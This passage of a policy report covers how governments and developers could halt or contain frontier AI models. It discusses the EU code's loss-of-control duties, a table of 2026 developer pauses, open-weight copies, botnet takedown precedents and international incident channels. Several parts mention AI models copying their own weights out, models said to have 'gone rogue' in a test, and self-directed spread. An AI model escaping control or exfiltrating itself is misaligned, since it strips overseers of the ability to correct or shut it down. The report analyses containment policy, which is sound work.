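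These powers weren't designed for an emergency lasting a few hours. The Commission must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond, though it can shorten this in urgent cases. Its authority to restrict a model also covers only the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model from Europe and continue using it in California. Ansari adds that the AI Act's duties cover models used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but that regulators have not yet worked out how to apply them to a model in use.

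The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, addresses loss of control much more directly than the state laws do. Every signatory with a model of this kind must assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable must take further measures, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model. But the company sets the standard for what is acceptable, as it does under the state laws.

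The code also requires earlier warnings. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including when a model copies its own weights out of the company. A state would learn of such a breach only if someone was hurt or the deception clause applied. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has refused.

### The pauses of 2026

In practice, developers themselves made the decisions to stop work in the summer and autumn of 2026:

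| Date of announcement or report | Developer | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Hacking evaluations with outside partners, and reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training |
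| By September 25 | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| September 28 | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disclosed in September that the company had also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. No government is known to have ordered any of these pauses.

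The developers stopped activities that the proposed federal shutdown power might not have covered, including training and internal tests. They could do so quickly because they knew their own systems and needed nobody's permission. But each company decided when the danger was serious enough to stop and when it was safe to resume. Their competitors did not have to pause, so a company that stopped for months would risk falling behind.

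A state could make such decisions more binding by requiring a framework to list the events that trigger a pause and name who can end it. Current laws leave such promises optional, and Anthropic dropped its own in February.

The target of an attack can also stop it. Hugging Face shut down the intrusion in July before it knew who was responsible. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that much of the near-term danger comes from poor containment, which any organization can improve on its own computers without owning a frontier model. It calls the claim that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue" misleading, because the models did what the test asked and OpenAI had failed to enforce any limits. If this is right, better isolation and faster alerts would prevent more incidents than a government shutdown order.

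### Copies that no government can recall

A court cannot get every copy of a model deleted once its weights are public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI scheduled the release of the full weights of its Kimi K3 model for July 27, 2026. The UK and US governments' testing institutes jointly assessed K3 that month. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards off, succeeded in six or seven.

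Large models are hard to run in secret, at least for now. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 trillion bytes, the memory of about 18 high-end chips with 80 gigabytes each. A stray copy would probably need a data center, whose owner could notice it and turn it off. Governments could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent that much computing power. Ansari warns, however, that smaller models can run on ordinary computers. He studied twenty controls and rates none as adequate against a technically advanced government that runs a model itself.

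Governments have some experience stopping software that spreads by itself. In 2011 a federal court let the Justice Department take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a program that had infected many computers. The government then sent infected machines in the United States a command to stop the program. A state court has no comparable power over computers across the country.

International cooperation has been slower and less complete. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008. Researchers, companies and internet registries worked together to block the web addresses its makers could use to control it. For one version, they had to block addresses under about 110 national and other top-level domains. This largely cut the makers off from the worm, but many computers stayed infected for years. Blocking addresses would be less effective against an AI model that could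 plan for itself, because it might not need instructions from its makers.

### Warnings and inspections between countries

After President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25, 2026, that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. The channel could help if, for example, an American model attacked a Chinese power company. US officials could identify the source and tell the developer to stop the attack, and Chinese officials would have less reason to assume that it was deliberate.

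A channel works only if the other side answers, and China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The AI channel also gives neither government authority over companies in the other country. It would help more if the two sides agreed in advance on which incidents to report, how soon, and what each would do to contain a system on its own territory.

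Some researchers want countries to verify that limits on AI development are being followed, as well as exchange warnings. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in 2023. Specialized chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were processing, developers would keep enough information to explain each large training run, and inspectors would check the saved weights against the developers' information. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build a hidden supply. These checks could reveal a forbidden training run. A register of large computing clusters would also help officials work out where an escaped model might be running.

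Ansari argues for agreements among several countries because those countries could recognize one another's certificates and inspectors. But they would have to let foreign inspectors examine some of their most valuable computers. An agreement would also do little about governments that stayed outside it, or about models small enough to run without a large cluster.

US states cannot make treaties, and Congress must approve any binding compact between a state and a foreign government. States have some room for looser cooperation. In 2020 a federal judge upheld California's agreement with Quebec to link their carbon permit markets. California could arrange to exchange warnings with a foreign testing institute, although SB 53 does not provide for sharing incident reports abroad.

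### What states can still contribute

States can help preserve the evidence that other governments would need. The Illinois act makes developers keep unredacted documents, but it doesn't require them to save a model's weights and activity logs after an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would require saving them when the government issued an emergency order. A state could adopt the same rule without claiming any power to shut a model down. In the meantime, an attorney general can demand records in an investigation, and a court may punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

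Whistleblower protections in California and Illinois could allow employees to give a warning before their company has decided whether it must file a report. From January 2027, protected employees in Illinois will be able to call the attorney general's existing Workplace Rights Hotline. In an emergency, the warning would be useful only if the person answering knew which federal official or company could act on it.

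State laws can also put pressure on Congress. Lau and colleagues suggest that states may move faster than Congress on technology after the November elections, in which Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states. But state laws have not always led to a federal one. In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to tell people when hackers had stolen their data. Every other state had followed by 2018, but Congress has still not passed a general law requiring this.
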